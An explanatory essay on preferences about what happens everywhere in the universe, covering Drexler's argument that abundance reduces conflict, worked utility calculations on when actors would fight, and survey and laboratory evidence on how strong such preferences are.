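# Preferences about the whole universe, and why a large share of wealth does not satisfy them

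## What is a preference about the whole universe?

A universe-wide preference is a preference about what happens everywhere, including places its holder will never visit or own. For example, someone might want nobody anywhere to worship a false god. Economists and philosophers have argued about this general kind of preference since at least the 1960s, because it creates problems for any theory based on adding up what people want and trying to supply it. Writers on the long-term future have since taken up the subject because technology might one day make people rich enough to own galaxies, and even that might not satisfy everyone.

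*Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts with a society of a million people who each own a distant galaxy and must decide what to do with it. Suppose two of them are Ruth and Pavel. Ruth wants a comfortable life, with a good house, good health, company and an occasional steak. One galaxy provides vastly more of this than she can use, so a second would help her only a little, perhaps as insurance. Pavel wants nobody anywhere to eat animals. He can forbid it in his own galaxy, and in a second if he acquires one, but people in the other 999,998 can still eat what they like. If the second galaxy's previous owner already ate only plants, acquiring it gains him nothing.

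In economics, a preference is a ranking of outcomes. Someone who prefers A to B considers A better and would choose it if they could, but they can have the preference even if nobody can offer them the choice. A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person ranks higher. The sizes of the gaps between the numbers also represent how the person would gamble. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which Annie and Bob each have an even chance of owning 100 units of resources or 10. Annie's utility equals the number of units, so she values the gamble as much as 55 units for certain. Bob's utility is the base-10 logarithm of the number of units, so he gets 2 from 100 units and 1 from 10. His average utility from the gamble is 1.5, the same as he would get from about 31.6 units for certain.

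Ruth is like Bob. If a galaxy holds 10,000 units, one galaxy gives Ruth a utility of 4 and two give her 4.3. The second galaxy adds 0.3, while going from one unit to ten adds 1.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off by its own preferences and none worse off (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* calls the resulting outcome "Pareto-superior"). Suppose astronomers find a galaxy that nobody owns, and Ruth gets it. If Ruth's guests will eat steak there, this is not a Pareto improvement, even though Ruth gains and nobody gives anything up, because Pavel is worse off by Pavel's own preferences.

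### What a preference is about, and how it responds to resources

Ruth and Pavel differ in two ways that are easy to confuse. Ruth's preference is about her own share, while Pavel's is about everyone's. They also differ in how far extra resources satisfy their preferences.

A preference is satiable if each addition of resources satisfies it by less than the one before, until more resources hardly matter. It is linear if twice the resources are worth twice as much, at any scale. It is a threshold preference if it is satisfied only when some condition holds everywhere, so that meeting the condition in some places is worth little or nothing. A preference of any of these three types can have either kind of object.

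| | About one's own share | About everyone's share |
|---|---|---|
| **Satiable** | A comfortable life | One protected forest, somewhere |
| **Linear** | As many copies of oneself as possible | As many happy lives as possible, wherever they are |
| **Threshold** | No machine anywhere on one's own land | No animal eaten anywhere |

People usually assume that someone's selfish wants are eventually satisfied as they get richer, but their moral wants are not. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* accepts this as a rough description of most people, but says a selfish want can be unlimited without being incoherent. Somebody might value 2,000 blissful copies of themselves exactly twice as much as 1,000, or might want to collect as many galaxies as possible. Such a person would want more at any level of wealth, even if they had no opinion about how anyone else should live.

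The protected forest is the opposite case. Someone who wants a forest protected may never see it and does not mind who owns it, so the preference is about the universe at large. Yet any one of the million galaxy owners could satisfy it quickly, and nobody would have to do anything more. A preference becomes hard to satisfy when it is about everyone's share and is also linear or has a threshold. Being about the universe at large is not enough by itself, and neither is having a threshold. A hermit who wants no machines on their own land has a preference with a threshold, but can satisfy it alone.

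"Satiable" is a practical term here and covers more than one kind of utility function. Ruth's logarithmic utility never stops rising, but it rises ever more slowly. Forethought's galaxy essay also considers a capped function, min(1, *x*), under which private goods beyond the first unit add no value. Ruth would care very little about a third galaxy, and someone with the capped function would not care about it at all.

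Telling a linear preference from a threshold preference takes more care, because people state both in the same words. In *What Is Equality?* (1981), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a man called Charles who hopes that no distinctive species will ever become extinct. Charles's reason suggests a linear preference. He thinks the world goes worse whenever any such species disappears, so the tenth species is still worth saving after nine have gone. Without that reason, his hope would sound like a threshold preference, which a single extinction would permanently frustrate.

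Pavel's preference can be read either way. If Pavel cares about each animal, ending meat-eating in one galaxy achieves about a millionth of what Pavel wants. If Pavel cares only that the universe be free of the practice, ending it in 999,999 galaxies achieves nothing until it also ends in the last one. It would be strange to attribute such a pure threshold to anyone, since it implies that Pavel would make no effort to reduce the number of meat-eating galaxies from a million to one. Most people who say "nowhere" probably want something in between, where each reduction is a gain and eliminating the practice entirely brings an extra one.

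### A formula

A simple formula holds most of this together:

*U* = *v*(*x*) + *w* × *R*

Here *U* is a person's utility, *x* is that person's own share, and *v*(*x*) is the value they get from it. *R* measures how others use the rest, and *w* is the weight the person puts on that. For Ruth, *w* is zero. If *R* is the number of other galaxies where people eat animals, Pavel's *w* is negative. If *R* is the number where people worship the right god, a missionary's *w* is positive. The sign depends on how one defines *R*, so the missionary's *w* would be negative if *R* counted the galaxies where people don't worship that god. For a linear preference, *R* is a count. For a threshold preference, *R* is 1 if the condition holds everywhere and 0 otherwise.

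Suppose that Pavel also likes comfort, on the same logarithmic scale as Ruth, and that *w* is −0.001. He then minds meat-eating only mildly, losing a thousandth of a point for each galaxy where people eat meat. If everyone else eats meat, the other galaxies lower his total by about 1,000 points, while owning one galaxy adds 4. A second galaxy adds 0.3 points for comfort and 0.001 for the animals spared, raising his total from about −996.0 to about −995.7. A tenfold increase in his private wealth makes up for a thousand meat-eating galaxies, and there are nearly a million of them.

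Charles is in the same position on a smaller scale. In Dworkin's story the government builds a useful dam at the cost of a small fish, the snail darter, and Charles is so disappointed, and cares so little about anything else, that only a vast sum of public money could bring him back to the general level of satisfaction. Even then the money would not work by making Charles comfortable. Charles would spend it lobbying for other species. (Dworkin thought that equality required no such payment.)

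The formula closely resembles ones already in use. In the galaxy essay, Forethought gave each person the utility √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*, where *x* is spending on basics such as food and shelter, *y* is spending on simulations of oneself, and *g* is everybody's total spending on something that all of them value. The square root makes the basics satiable, and the other two terms are linear. With these weights, a person values a dollar spent on their own simulations five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications*, an essay on the mathematics of concern for others, also uses constant weights, but attaches them to other people, each with a personal utility equal to the logarithm of their wealth.

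Someone who puts a positive weight on another person's utility is pleased when that person gets what they want. If Pavel cared about Ruth in this way, he would be pleased that she has her steak. But Pavel cares about what Ruth does, judged by his own standards, and not about whether she enjoys it. One person can have both kinds of concern, in which case they conflict.

Adding the two terms is also a simplification. It assumes that how much Pavel cares about the rest of the universe does not depend on Pavel's wealth. This is an empirical claim about people, and it may be false.

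### Rivals and smoke

Two more familiar things resemble these preferences. One is the positional good, whose value lies in having more of it than others have. Forethought gives the example of a person who wants more galactic-scale art installations than a cosmic rival. Like Pavel, this person minds what somebody else has, and a negative weight on the rival's installations would describe part of the attitude. But this person is comparing the rival's holdings with their own, and would be equally satisfied by building faster or by the rival going bankrupt. Pavel is not comparing anything. Pavel would be no happier if the neighbours lost half their wealth and went on eating meat, but would be delighted if they grew ten times richer and gave it up.

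The other is the ordinary spillover, or externality, which is an effect of a transaction on people who are not party to it. The standard example is pollution. Smoke from a factory harms the lungs of people downwind whatever they think about factories, and a filter or enough distance will stop it. But Pavel objects to the meal itself, and nothing travels from Ruth's kitchen to him that a filter could block.

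Some cases fall in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who cannot bear the sight of white socks in sandals. Light physically reaches them, but it harms only people with a certain taste, and they could look away. Looking away would not help Pavel, because he has never seen the thing he objects to.

Whether things people cannot see can harm them depends on what it means for a life to go well. Dworkin's 1981 article distinguishes two kinds of theory. On success theories, people's welfare depends on how far they fulfil their preferences, goals and ambitions. On conscious-state theories, it depends on experiences such as enjoyment and dissatisfaction. If only experience matters, a convincing lie that everyone has turned vegetarian would solve Pavel's problem. On a success theory that goes by the facts, the lie would leave the preference as unfulfilled as before. (Dworkin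 noticed that a success theory could instead go by what people believe about their success.) Pavel would presumably reject the lie, since the preference was about the animals rather than Pavel's own peace of mind.

### The vocabulary

Over the past sixty years, writers have used several terms for these preferences, and the terms do not mean quite the same thing. In *Political Argument*, the political theorist Brian Barry (1965) made an early version of the distinction by separating privately oriented wants, which concern what happens to oneself or one's family, from publicly oriented wants, which concern matters that may never affect one's own life. He also introduced "want-regarding" principles, under which a policy is judged by how far it gives people what they want, and "ideal-regarding" principles, which bring in some other standard. Anyone who judges policies by people's wants then has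 to decide whether to count the publicly oriented ones.

A nosy preference, also called a meddlesome one, is a preference about how other people live their own lives. The word "nosy" comes from economics. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, which proves a theorem about liberty and unanimous agreement, Amartya Sen (1970) imagined a majority that would like your walls white when you want them pink, or that is "nosey enough" to feel that you must sleep on your back when you would rather sleep on your belly.

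The more neutral term "external preference" comes from Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). BLTC Research's *Preference*, a short reference page on utilitarianism, summarizes his distinction as one between personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, and external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. Dworkin made the distinction to argue that collective decisions should ignore external preferences.

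By 1981 Dworkin had divided preferences into three categories. Political preferences concern how the community should distribute goods, resources and opportunities to others. They need not amount to a theory; a particular sympathy for orphans is enough. Impersonal preferences concern things other than one's own or other people's lives, such as the advance of science, or life on Mars, which Charles also hopes for. Personal preferences concern one's own experiences or situation. Nosy preferences fit this scheme badly. Wanting your neighbour to sleep on his back is neither political, because it doesn't concern the distribution of goods, nor impersonal, because it concerns another person's life. Dworkin conceded that some preferences would be hard to classify. Pavel's is impersonal if he mainly cares about the fate of the animals, and external in the 1977 sense if he mainly cares about what people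 do to them.

The term "universe-wide" is recent. Lukas Finnveden's *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) uses "universe-wide values" for values whose holder, if able to have a large enough effect outside our light cone (the region that anything we do could ever reach), would put that effect above everything else in deciding how to act. This report uses the term more broadly, so it also covers a person who wants one forest somewhere. Finnveden adds that most people probably have such values as one component among several, which seems more realistic than a Pavel who thinks of nothing else.

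"Nosy" is an unkind word for many of these preferences. A person who wants nobody anywhere to be a slave has a preference about how slaveholders run their own households. A bigot who wants people of another race kept poor has a nosy preference in the same formal sense, and the formula doesn't distinguish which of them is right. Forethought's examples of things people want for moral reasons include less poverty in distant countries and an end to factory farming.

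People can have preferences about others' conduct without disapproving of it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a future where machines can do every task. A person there would still have a real reason to do something unaided if someone they cared about happened to want them to. He thought subtler versions of this were common. Some traditions, for instance, do not survive if robots perform the rituals, so anyone who wants such a tradition to continue wants other people to take part.

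## Why is abundance expected to reduce conflict, and where does the argument stop working?

Ruth has little reason to fight anyone for a second galaxy, because it would hardly add to her comfort and she might lose the one she has. If most people's wants were like hers, a society rich enough to hand out galaxies should be peaceful. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made a similar argument in a 2018 talk in London and in an essay with the same title six years later. He was thinking of the wealth that advanced AI might produce, and of the states and companies that might otherwise fight over it.

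### Drexler's argument

Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, starts with two actors, A and B, who divide a fixed quantity of resources. This is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. Drexler then measures utility on a logarithmic scale, like Ruth's, but the conflict remains. If each starts with half and A's share rises to 90%, A gains 0.59 points (using natural logarithms), while B, left with 10%, loses 1.61. B loses more than A gains, but A still prefers the change.

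Next, the total grows by half, to 1.5. Both sides can now gain, for example by taking 0.75 each. But A does better by keeping all the growth, which gives A 1.0 and leaves B at 0.5. A does better still by taking 90% of the total, which gives A 1.35 and reduces B to 0.15. Both sides therefore still have a reason to fight over how the total is divided.

Then the total grows a thousandfold, to 1,000 units. If A takes 90%, B still has 100 units, 200 times what B started with. Drexler pointed out in the talk that keeping all the growth, which used to be the milder of the two greedy options, is now the more extreme, because it leaves B with 0.5 units out of 1,000. An equal share gives A 500 units, a thousand times A's original holding. Drexler argues that after a gain of that size, the difference between 50% and 90% looks small, and that getting some substantial share matters most to A.

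The last step in the argument is that trying to take everything provokes opposition and risks a war that could destroy both sides. In the talk, Drexler concluded that, given this risk, the attempt has a negative expected value, so the best policy is to aim for a division that others will consider reasonably fair. He called the region of outcomes where every party gains enormously "Paretotopia". He did not say how likely success would have to be to make the attempt worthwhile, which is the most important number missing from the argument.

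Decision-makers have not faced such a choice before. Drexler puts the usual growth of the world economy at around 3.5% a year. At that rate, the economy takes about 12 years to grow by half and about 200 years to grow a thousandfold, far longer than governments plan for. The argument works only if the whole expansion happens within the period decision-makers are considering, and Drexler thinks AI could bring that about.

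### Judging the gain from the starting position

Under logarithmic utility, taking 90% instead of 50% multiplies A's holding by 1.8, which adds 0.59 points whether the total is 1.5 or 1,000. Logarithmic utility alone therefore does not make the difference between the two shares small.

In a footnote, Drexler imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year for personal consumption. In one scenario, their income either stays at $100,000 or rises to $200,000. In the other, it rises to either $100 million or $200 million. Under logarithmic utility, both differences have the same value, but most people would be far more motivated to double their current income than to double a windfall that had already changed their life. Drexler infers that the value of a difference depends on the position from which someone judges it. The gain must therefore be judged from the actors' position before the expansion.

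This may be true of people, but the argument doesn't depend on it. It can rest on how much A could gain by being greedy compared with how much A would risk. When the total is 1.5, moving from 0.5 to an equal share is worth 0.41 points to A, and taking 90% instead adds another 0.59, which more than doubles the gain. When the total is 1,000, moving to an equal share is worth 6.91 points, and taking 90% still adds 0.59. If a failed attempt to take 90% would send A back to 0.5, A risks 0.41 points in the first case and 6.91 in the second for the same extra 0.59.

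So ordinary logarithmic utility is enough for abundance to reduce conflict, as long as trying to take more is risky. If A could take 90% without risk, A would have as much reason to do so after a thousandfold expansion as after a small one. Only an actor with the capped utility function described earlier would not bother.

### What the argument leaves out

Drexler says a framework based on resources captures "only one facet of a complex reality". He thinks that war began as a struggle for land and that its causes, which now include religion, ethnicity and grievance, have become partly independent of that origin. He adds that even if competition for resources vanished, its effects would persist.

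Drexler is fairly relaxed about status. In the talk he described a future where the billionaires remain on top and build starships, while the global poor remain at the bottom and have only orbital spacecraft, so everyone keeps their rank and nobody is poor. He is more concerned about domination, writing that "the value placed on power over others remains problematic". If A wants B to obey, no quantity of resources can provide both A's authority and B's independence. Drexler connects this problem to security among unequal actors. He believes that good defences can stop one actor's resources from threatening another's safety, but leaves the details for further work.

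Pavel wants Ruth to stop eating animals, and he could want this without fearing her or enjoying giving her orders. If someone persuaded her to stop, he would be satisfied without having any power over her. Perfect defences would keep Ruth safe from Pavel but would not satisfy his preference. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on the general point. Christiano grants that having far more resources to share would remove this kind of conflict to the extent that people want happy, normal lives, but says many people also have preferences about what happens in the world.

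In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) consider an economy so large that 5% of its output could give every human a basic income of $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare and entertainment. By their calculation, world output would have to grow 50 to 75 times, or about six doublings. In such an economy, a small amount of goodwill can have large effects. They imagine a planner who cares mostly about consumers who want meat, and slightly about animals. While the economy is small, the planner may allow factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. Once the economy is large enough, the planner discourages factory farming, as long as the concern for animals is greater than zero.

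But Bostrom and colleagues apply this argument only to satiable values that face "no direct opposition" and compete with stronger values only for resources. The planner's two concerns compete through the price of meat, so more wealth can satisfy both. Ruth and Pavel disagree about the steak itself, so more wealth would not resolve their conflict. In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that technology might resolve such conflicts, by producing bioengineered meat or by letting people redesign their taste buds to prefer plants. That would work if Pavel cares about the animals and Ruth is happy with the substitute, but not if Ruth insists on real steak or Pavel also objects to people enjoying the imitation.

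### A worked example with logarithmic utility

A small calculation shows how much depends on the type of preference. The numbers are hypothetical, picked for convenience, and are not estimates of anyone's real preferences or chances.

Two actors hold 0.5 units each, and total resources are about to grow a thousandfold. They can agree to split the total evenly, taking 500 each, or contest it, in which case the winner gets 999.5 and the loser keeps 0.5. An actor's break-even odds are the chance of winning at which it is indifferent between contesting and accepting the agreed share. For now, the example assumes that contesting uses up no resources.

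With logarithmic utility, the break-even chance *p* satisfies

*p* × ln 999.5 + (1 − *p*) × ln 0.5 = ln 500

which gives *p* = ln 1000 / ln 1999, or about 91%. An actor with a 90% chance of winning would still rather have half. The two actors' chances add up to 100%, so unless one of them is overwhelmingly stronger, or thinks it is, neither wants to fight. If resources grow only 1.5-fold, the choice is between 0.75 for certain and a gamble between 1.0 and 0.5. The break-even odds are then ln 1.5 / ln 2, or about 58%, so a modest advantage is enough to make a contest attractive.

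Abundance deters conflict here because losing hurts much more than winning helps. Falling from 500 to 0.5 subtracts 6.91 points, while rising from 500 to 999.5 adds only 0.69. A harsher defeat strengthens the effect. If the loser kept only a thousandth of its original 0.5, a side would need about a 95% chance of winning to break even. Forethought found a similar figure, about 92.5%, in a model of two great powers racing for control of the future's resources.

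The calculation also shows why Drexler insists, in the same footnote, that the actors must effectively face a single decision. Ten doublings multiply resources by 1,024. But if the actors consider each doubling separately, without looking ahead to the next, then each time an actor with one unit can either take two for certain or gamble between three and one. The gamble breaks even when the probability of winning is ln 2 / ln 3, or about 63%. The same total growth therefore deters conflict much less when actors consider only one doubling at a time.

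### Linear and threshold preferences

Now suppose each actor wants as much of the universe as possible run its own way, and its utility equals the fraction it controls. After a thousandfold expansion, an even split is worth 0.5, winning is worth 0.9995 and losing is worth 0.0005. Winning adds 0.4995 to the even split and losing subtracts the same amount, so the break-even odds are exactly 50%. After a 1.5-fold expansion, winning gives the actor two thirds of the total and losing gives it one third. The gain and the loss are again equal, so the break-even odds are still 50%.

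Growth has no effect on the odds because it makes the universe larger without changing what half of it is worth to such an actor. It does raise the stakes, because the actors in the example fight only over the new resources, and after a large expansion almost all resources are new. For an actor with a 60% chance of winning, a contest beats an even split by about 0.03 after 1.5-fold growth and by about 0.10 after thousandfold growth. The larger expansion therefore gives the stronger side roughly three times the incentive to fight.

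Agreement is still possible. An actor with a 60% chance of winning would accept about 60% of the universe, and its rival would accept about 40%. If fighting would waste any resources, both would prefer that division to a fight, and trade might improve on it. But they have to agree on who is stronger, whereas an actor with logarithmic utility hardly needs to know this. Strong defences would also help by lowering an attacker's chance of winning.

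A threshold preference is more dangerous. Each actor's utility is 1 if the whole universe is run its way, and 0 otherwise. In the example so far, even the winner gets 0, because the loser still runs half a unit, so the winner has a reason to take that half unit too. An even split is worth 0, and so is a 99% share, while a contest that gives the winner everything is worth *p*. Before the costs of conflict, any chance of total victory is therefore better than any share short of the whole, and growth does not change this.

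If an actor values only control of the whole universe, only the damage from conflict deters it from fighting. If total victory is worth 100 points and fighting subtracts 5 points whether the actor wins or loses, the actor fights whenever its chance of winning is above 5%. When both actors have such preferences, no division of the universe gives either of them anything they value.

Few people would hold such a pure threshold, as the case of Pavel suggested, but a preference that isn't absolute can still make a weak actor willing to fight. Suppose an actor values each part of the universe equally and also gets a bonus if it controls everything. If the bonus is worth as much as all the parts together, the break-even odds for total victory fall from 50% to 25%. If it is worth four times as much, they fall to 10%.

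### When people want comfort and something more

Most people presumably want comfort for themselves and also care to some degree about the rest of the world. Even if the second concern is weak, abundance may not keep the peace. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that as people get richer, they meet their satiable wants and spend the rest on whatever they tire of most slowly. This could be helping others, but it could equally be an ideology or a rivalry. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Forethought's summary of the same work, adds that after superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) many groups might value resources linearly, because they will already have satisfied their other preferences.

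The worked example also shows this if each actor gets logarithmic utility from its holding, plus 0.1 points for every unit run its own way. At the starting holding of 0.5 units, a little more of the resource adds twenty times as much utility through comfort (the logarithmic term) as through the 0.1-point term, but by 500 units the 0.1-point term adds fifty times as much as comfort does. The table gives the break-even odds, with the loser again keeping 0.5 units.

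| Growth in resources | Logarithmic only | Logarithmic plus 0.1 per unit | Linear only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 58% | 58% | 50% |
| 10-fold | 78% | 72% | 50% |
| 100-fold | 87% | 63% | 50% |
| 1,000-fold | 91% | 53% | 50% |

In the middle column, abundance first makes the actors more peaceful and then less so. Someone who observed them only up to tenfold growth would conclude that Drexler was right and would not expect the reversal.

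The reversal depends on the actors caring about the amount of the universe run their way. If they care about the fraction instead, the second concern cannot grow without limit, because a fraction never exceeds 1. Suppose control of the whole universe is worth 10 points, as much as multiplying one's wealth by about 22,000. The break-even odds then rise from 51% after 1.5-fold growth to 68% after thousandfold growth. Abundance still helps, though much less than when the actors want only comfort. Which version fits a real person depends on whether they would care more about the same fraction of a larger universe, which people rarely state.

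### Disliking what the rival does

So far each actor has been indifferent to what the other does with its share. Pavel is not. Let each actor have linear utility, but subtract *d* points for the fraction run by its rival, so that *d* plays the part of a negative *w* in the earlier formula. If the actor controls a fraction *a*, its rival controls 1 − *a*, and

*U* = *a* − *d*(1 − *a*) = (1 + *d*)*a* − *d*

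This is the earlier linear utility multiplied by (1 + *d*) and shifted down by *d*. Neither change affects which gamble the actor prefers, so the break-even odds stay at 50%. But the gap between winning and losing grows by a factor of (1 + *d*). For an actor with a 60% chance of winning, a contest beats an even split by about 0.1 if *d* is 0, by 0.2 if *d* is 1, and by 0.5 if *d* is 4. These numbers are also the largest loss the actor will accept in order to fight, if the loss is of something like comfort and hurts equally whatever *d* is. Dislike of the rival therefore makes the stronger side willing to accept larger losses to fight. The weaker side becomes more eager to settle, because defeat is worse by the same factor.

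If fighting damages the universe itself, dislike can also change the chance of winning an actor needs before it prefers war. Suppose a war destroys a fifth of everything and the winner gets what remains. With *d* at 0, an actor needs a 62.5% chance of winning before it prefers war to an even split. With *d* at 1, it needs only 50%, because it dislikes its rival's half as much as it values its own, so an even split is worth no more to it than an empty universe. With *d* at 2, it needs only 46%, because the destruction is now a reason to fight. Drexler's warning that a war could destroy everything does not deter an actor who would rather see the universe empty than shared.

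*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first advanced AI and uses a similar quantity, the "enmity" *e* between teams. Each team gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a disaster leaves the universe to nobody, then *e* equals 1 + *d*. At an enmity of 1, a team is indifferent between a rival's success and such a disaster.

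In the model, each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, builds the first AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Cutting safety raises a team's chance of finishing first, and the benefit of finishing first is proportional to the enmity, *e*. If there are two teams, and their capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 that neither team knows, both choose complete safety at an enmity of 0.5. The chance of disaster is a third at 0.75 and a half at 1. Armstrong and colleagues mention enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but leave them out of the model. Every actor with a positive *d* has an enmity above 1.

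## How common are these preferences, and does wealth weaken them?

The worked examples in the last section used invented weights. Real weights are hard to observe because people like Pavel rarely get a chance to buy what they want. Most of the evidence comes from surveys about hypothetical choices and from laboratory experiments that give people a little power over a stranger.

### Paying for a coast one may never visit

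On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. Economists can estimate what such a spill costs people who fish or boat in the area from their behavior. But many Americans who never went there also minded the spill, and the state of Alaska, which was preparing to sue, wanted to know how much. Existence value, or passive use value, is what something is worth to people who don't use it. Economists can't infer it from what people buy, so they measure it by contingent valuation, a survey method in which researchers describe a specific change and ask respondents whether they would pay a stated price for it.

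*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) reports the survey that Alaska paid for. Interviewers visited a random sample of homes across the United States and questioned 1,043 people for about 40 minutes each, with a response rate of 75.2%. They showed maps and photographs, gave the number of dead birds, and described a plan to prevent a similar spill by having two Coast Guard ships escort every tanker through the sound for ten years. They then asked each person to vote for or against the plan at a one-time federal tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120 per household.

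The plan won 67% of the vote at a price of $10 and 34% at $120. Carson and colleagues combined these votes with answers to a follow-up question at a second price, and estimated that the median household would pay about $30. The average was higher, between about $54 and $97 depending on the statistical method, because a minority would pay a lot. The researchers multiplied the median by the number of English-speaking households to get $2.8 billion, which they offered as a lower bound. A different organization repeated the survey two years later and got almost the same results.

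About 71% of households would apparently pay more than $5. Some of the rest may have cared about the coast but thought that the oil companies should pay, or that the plan would fail. Only a third of respondents thought they were at all likely to visit Alaska, so preferences about distant places seem quite common. These preferences were also weak, since only 17 of the 1,043 respondents agreed to a price above 1% of their income, and no one actually had to pay. Alaska stood to gain from a high figure, although the researchers say that when two designs seemed equally good, they chose the one likely to give the lower figure.

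### Restricting strangers

Wanting a clean coast doesn't concern how anyone else lives, so it isn't nosy. To test for nosier preferences, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, gave 303 people in a Cologne laboratory the power to restrict a stranger's choices. The stranger would later choose among up to three pairs of payments, with one part of each pair due that day and the other six months later. In one menu, the options were nothing now and €15 later, €2 now and €12 later, or €4 now and €2 later. The participants, called "choice architects", could remove any options as long as they left at least one.

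The architects gained nothing by removing an option. They could also advise against it, so anyone who removed it presumably did not trust advice alone. Removing it also did not spare the stranger any temptation, because the stranger ranked all three options without knowing which were available.

The architects removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time, the middle one 11.6% of the time and the most patient one 5.1% of the time. About 62% of them removed at least one option, usually to stop a stranger from taking less money sooner. They intervened more often when impatience would cost the stranger more money.

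The architects generally believed they were helping. They were more lenient with strangers who said they were impatient and content with it than with those who said they were impatient and unhappy about it. But architects who made more patient choices for themselves also imposed more patience on others, and architects tended to overestimate how much other people's choices would resemble their own. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that people intervene as if to bring others' choices into line with their own ideals.

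This differs from Pavel's attitude. An architect might drop a restriction after learning that it did the stranger no good, but Pavel's objection to Ruth's steak does not depend on whether the steak is good for Ruth. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) treats the two attitudes as distinct. In its theory, an architect can worry about a stranger's mistakes, but can also simply prefer that the stranger choose one thing over another. Its experiments test whether better-informed strangers get more freedom. If architects only wanted to prevent mistakes caused by ignorance, informing the stranger would remove their reason to interfere.

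In *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), architects made rules for people who were deciding how much risk to take in a game for money. They could cap the risk, make people wait before deciding, or both. Architects used waiting periods in addition to caps, not instead of them. They expected that, with time to think, the average person would take less risk and so come closer to the choice the architects considered ideal.

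People react similarly to other people's trades. Ambuehl and colleagues also asked their architects about taxes on harmful products and limits on high-interest, short-term loans in a neighbouring country, where the rules would not affect them. Architects who had restricted strangers more in the laboratory tended to support these measures more, and lighter drinkers were more in favour of higher alcohol taxes there.

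Economists call a trade "repugnant" if some people want to make it and others want to prevent it. Organ sales are a standard example. People who condemn paying for a kidney may still approve of kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors without payment. Both involve one person giving a kidney to another, so the objection must be to the payment or to how it affects people's decisions. Ambuehl and colleagues mention a model that explains this objection by supposing that onlookers judge the seller's decision by their own preferences. An onlooker who would never sell a kidney may conclude that anyone who does is making a mistake.

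None of this shows how strong the preferences are, because removing an option was free for the architects, and so was supporting a tax in another country. A person who would interfere for free might not pay even one euro to do it.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known evidence on the strength of these preferences comes from research that Exxon sponsored, in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked visitors to shopping malls in Atlanta what they would pay to keep birds from dying in oil ponds. One group read that the plan would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. Someone with a linear preference should pay about a hundred times as much for a hundred times as many birds, at least while the payment is small compared with their income.

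Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, objected that the questionnaire also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, which made them sound alike, and that a few extremely high answers distorted the averages. After trimming the extremes, he found that payments did rise with the share of birds saved, from roughly $48 for the smallest number to $64 for the largest. But he conceded that the study should probably count as evidence that people ignore quantity.

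Other studies found a clearer response. Schkade and Payne gave the same bird questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered, and the median payment was twice as high for the largest number of birds as for the smallest. In another study, one group said what they would pay to protect a single wilderness area, and another group said what they would pay to protect all 57 areas on a list. The table compares the payments.

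| What people valued | Larger quantity ÷ smaller | Payment for larger ÷ payment for smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, mall questionnaire | 100 | 1.1 (averages) |
| Birds, thinking aloud | 100 | 2 (medians) |
| Wilderness, one area or all 57 | about 10, by acreage | 2.8 (averages) |

Carson counts more than 30 tests in which researchers asked separate groups about different quantities of a good. He argues that economic theory predicts only that people will pay at least as much for more of a good, and that predicting how much more requires strong extra assumptions. This is a fair defence of the survey method, but whether someone would be satisfied with one galaxy depends on how much more they would pay. A person who pays twice as much for a hundred times as many birds has a preference that is far from linear.

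One explanation is that people answered accurately and their preference is satiable. They want somebody to do something about the dying birds, and once that happens they want little more. Such people would be easy to satisfy in a rich universe and, like the person who wanted one forest protected somewhere, would have no reason to fight over the rest of its resources.

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who started the debate in the 1980s, and Jack Knetsch thought instead that the answers were symbolic, and that people were buying the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, which is much the same however many birds there are. Kahneman had earlier said that respondents were expressing ideological values. These two explanations could lead to very different behaviour in a dispute over galaxies. Someone who wants the satisfaction of contributing needs only an opportunity to contribute,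 but someone taking a stand on a principle may not care how many galaxies a rival offers to run by it, just as they didn't care how many birds the plan would save. They could then behave as if they had a threshold preference.

Carson replies that motives matter little to an economist, provided the person really would pay. This works for valuing an oil spill, because the survey describes the same damage that the court must judge. But galaxies are far outside the range of any survey, so we have to guess what people would want, and that guess depends on why they gave the answers they did.

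The third possibility is that the surveys were faulty. Respondents may treat a vaguely described good as standing for a larger one, think in different units from the researcher, or doubt that the plan would deliver what it promised. Carson illustrates how far wording can mislead with an American poll in which 22% of respondents appeared to say that the Holocaust never happened. The question contained a double negative, and the figure fell to 1% after the pollsters reworded it. If the bird survey had a similar fault, we can't infer anything about the preference from its flat answers, and the preference might even be linear.

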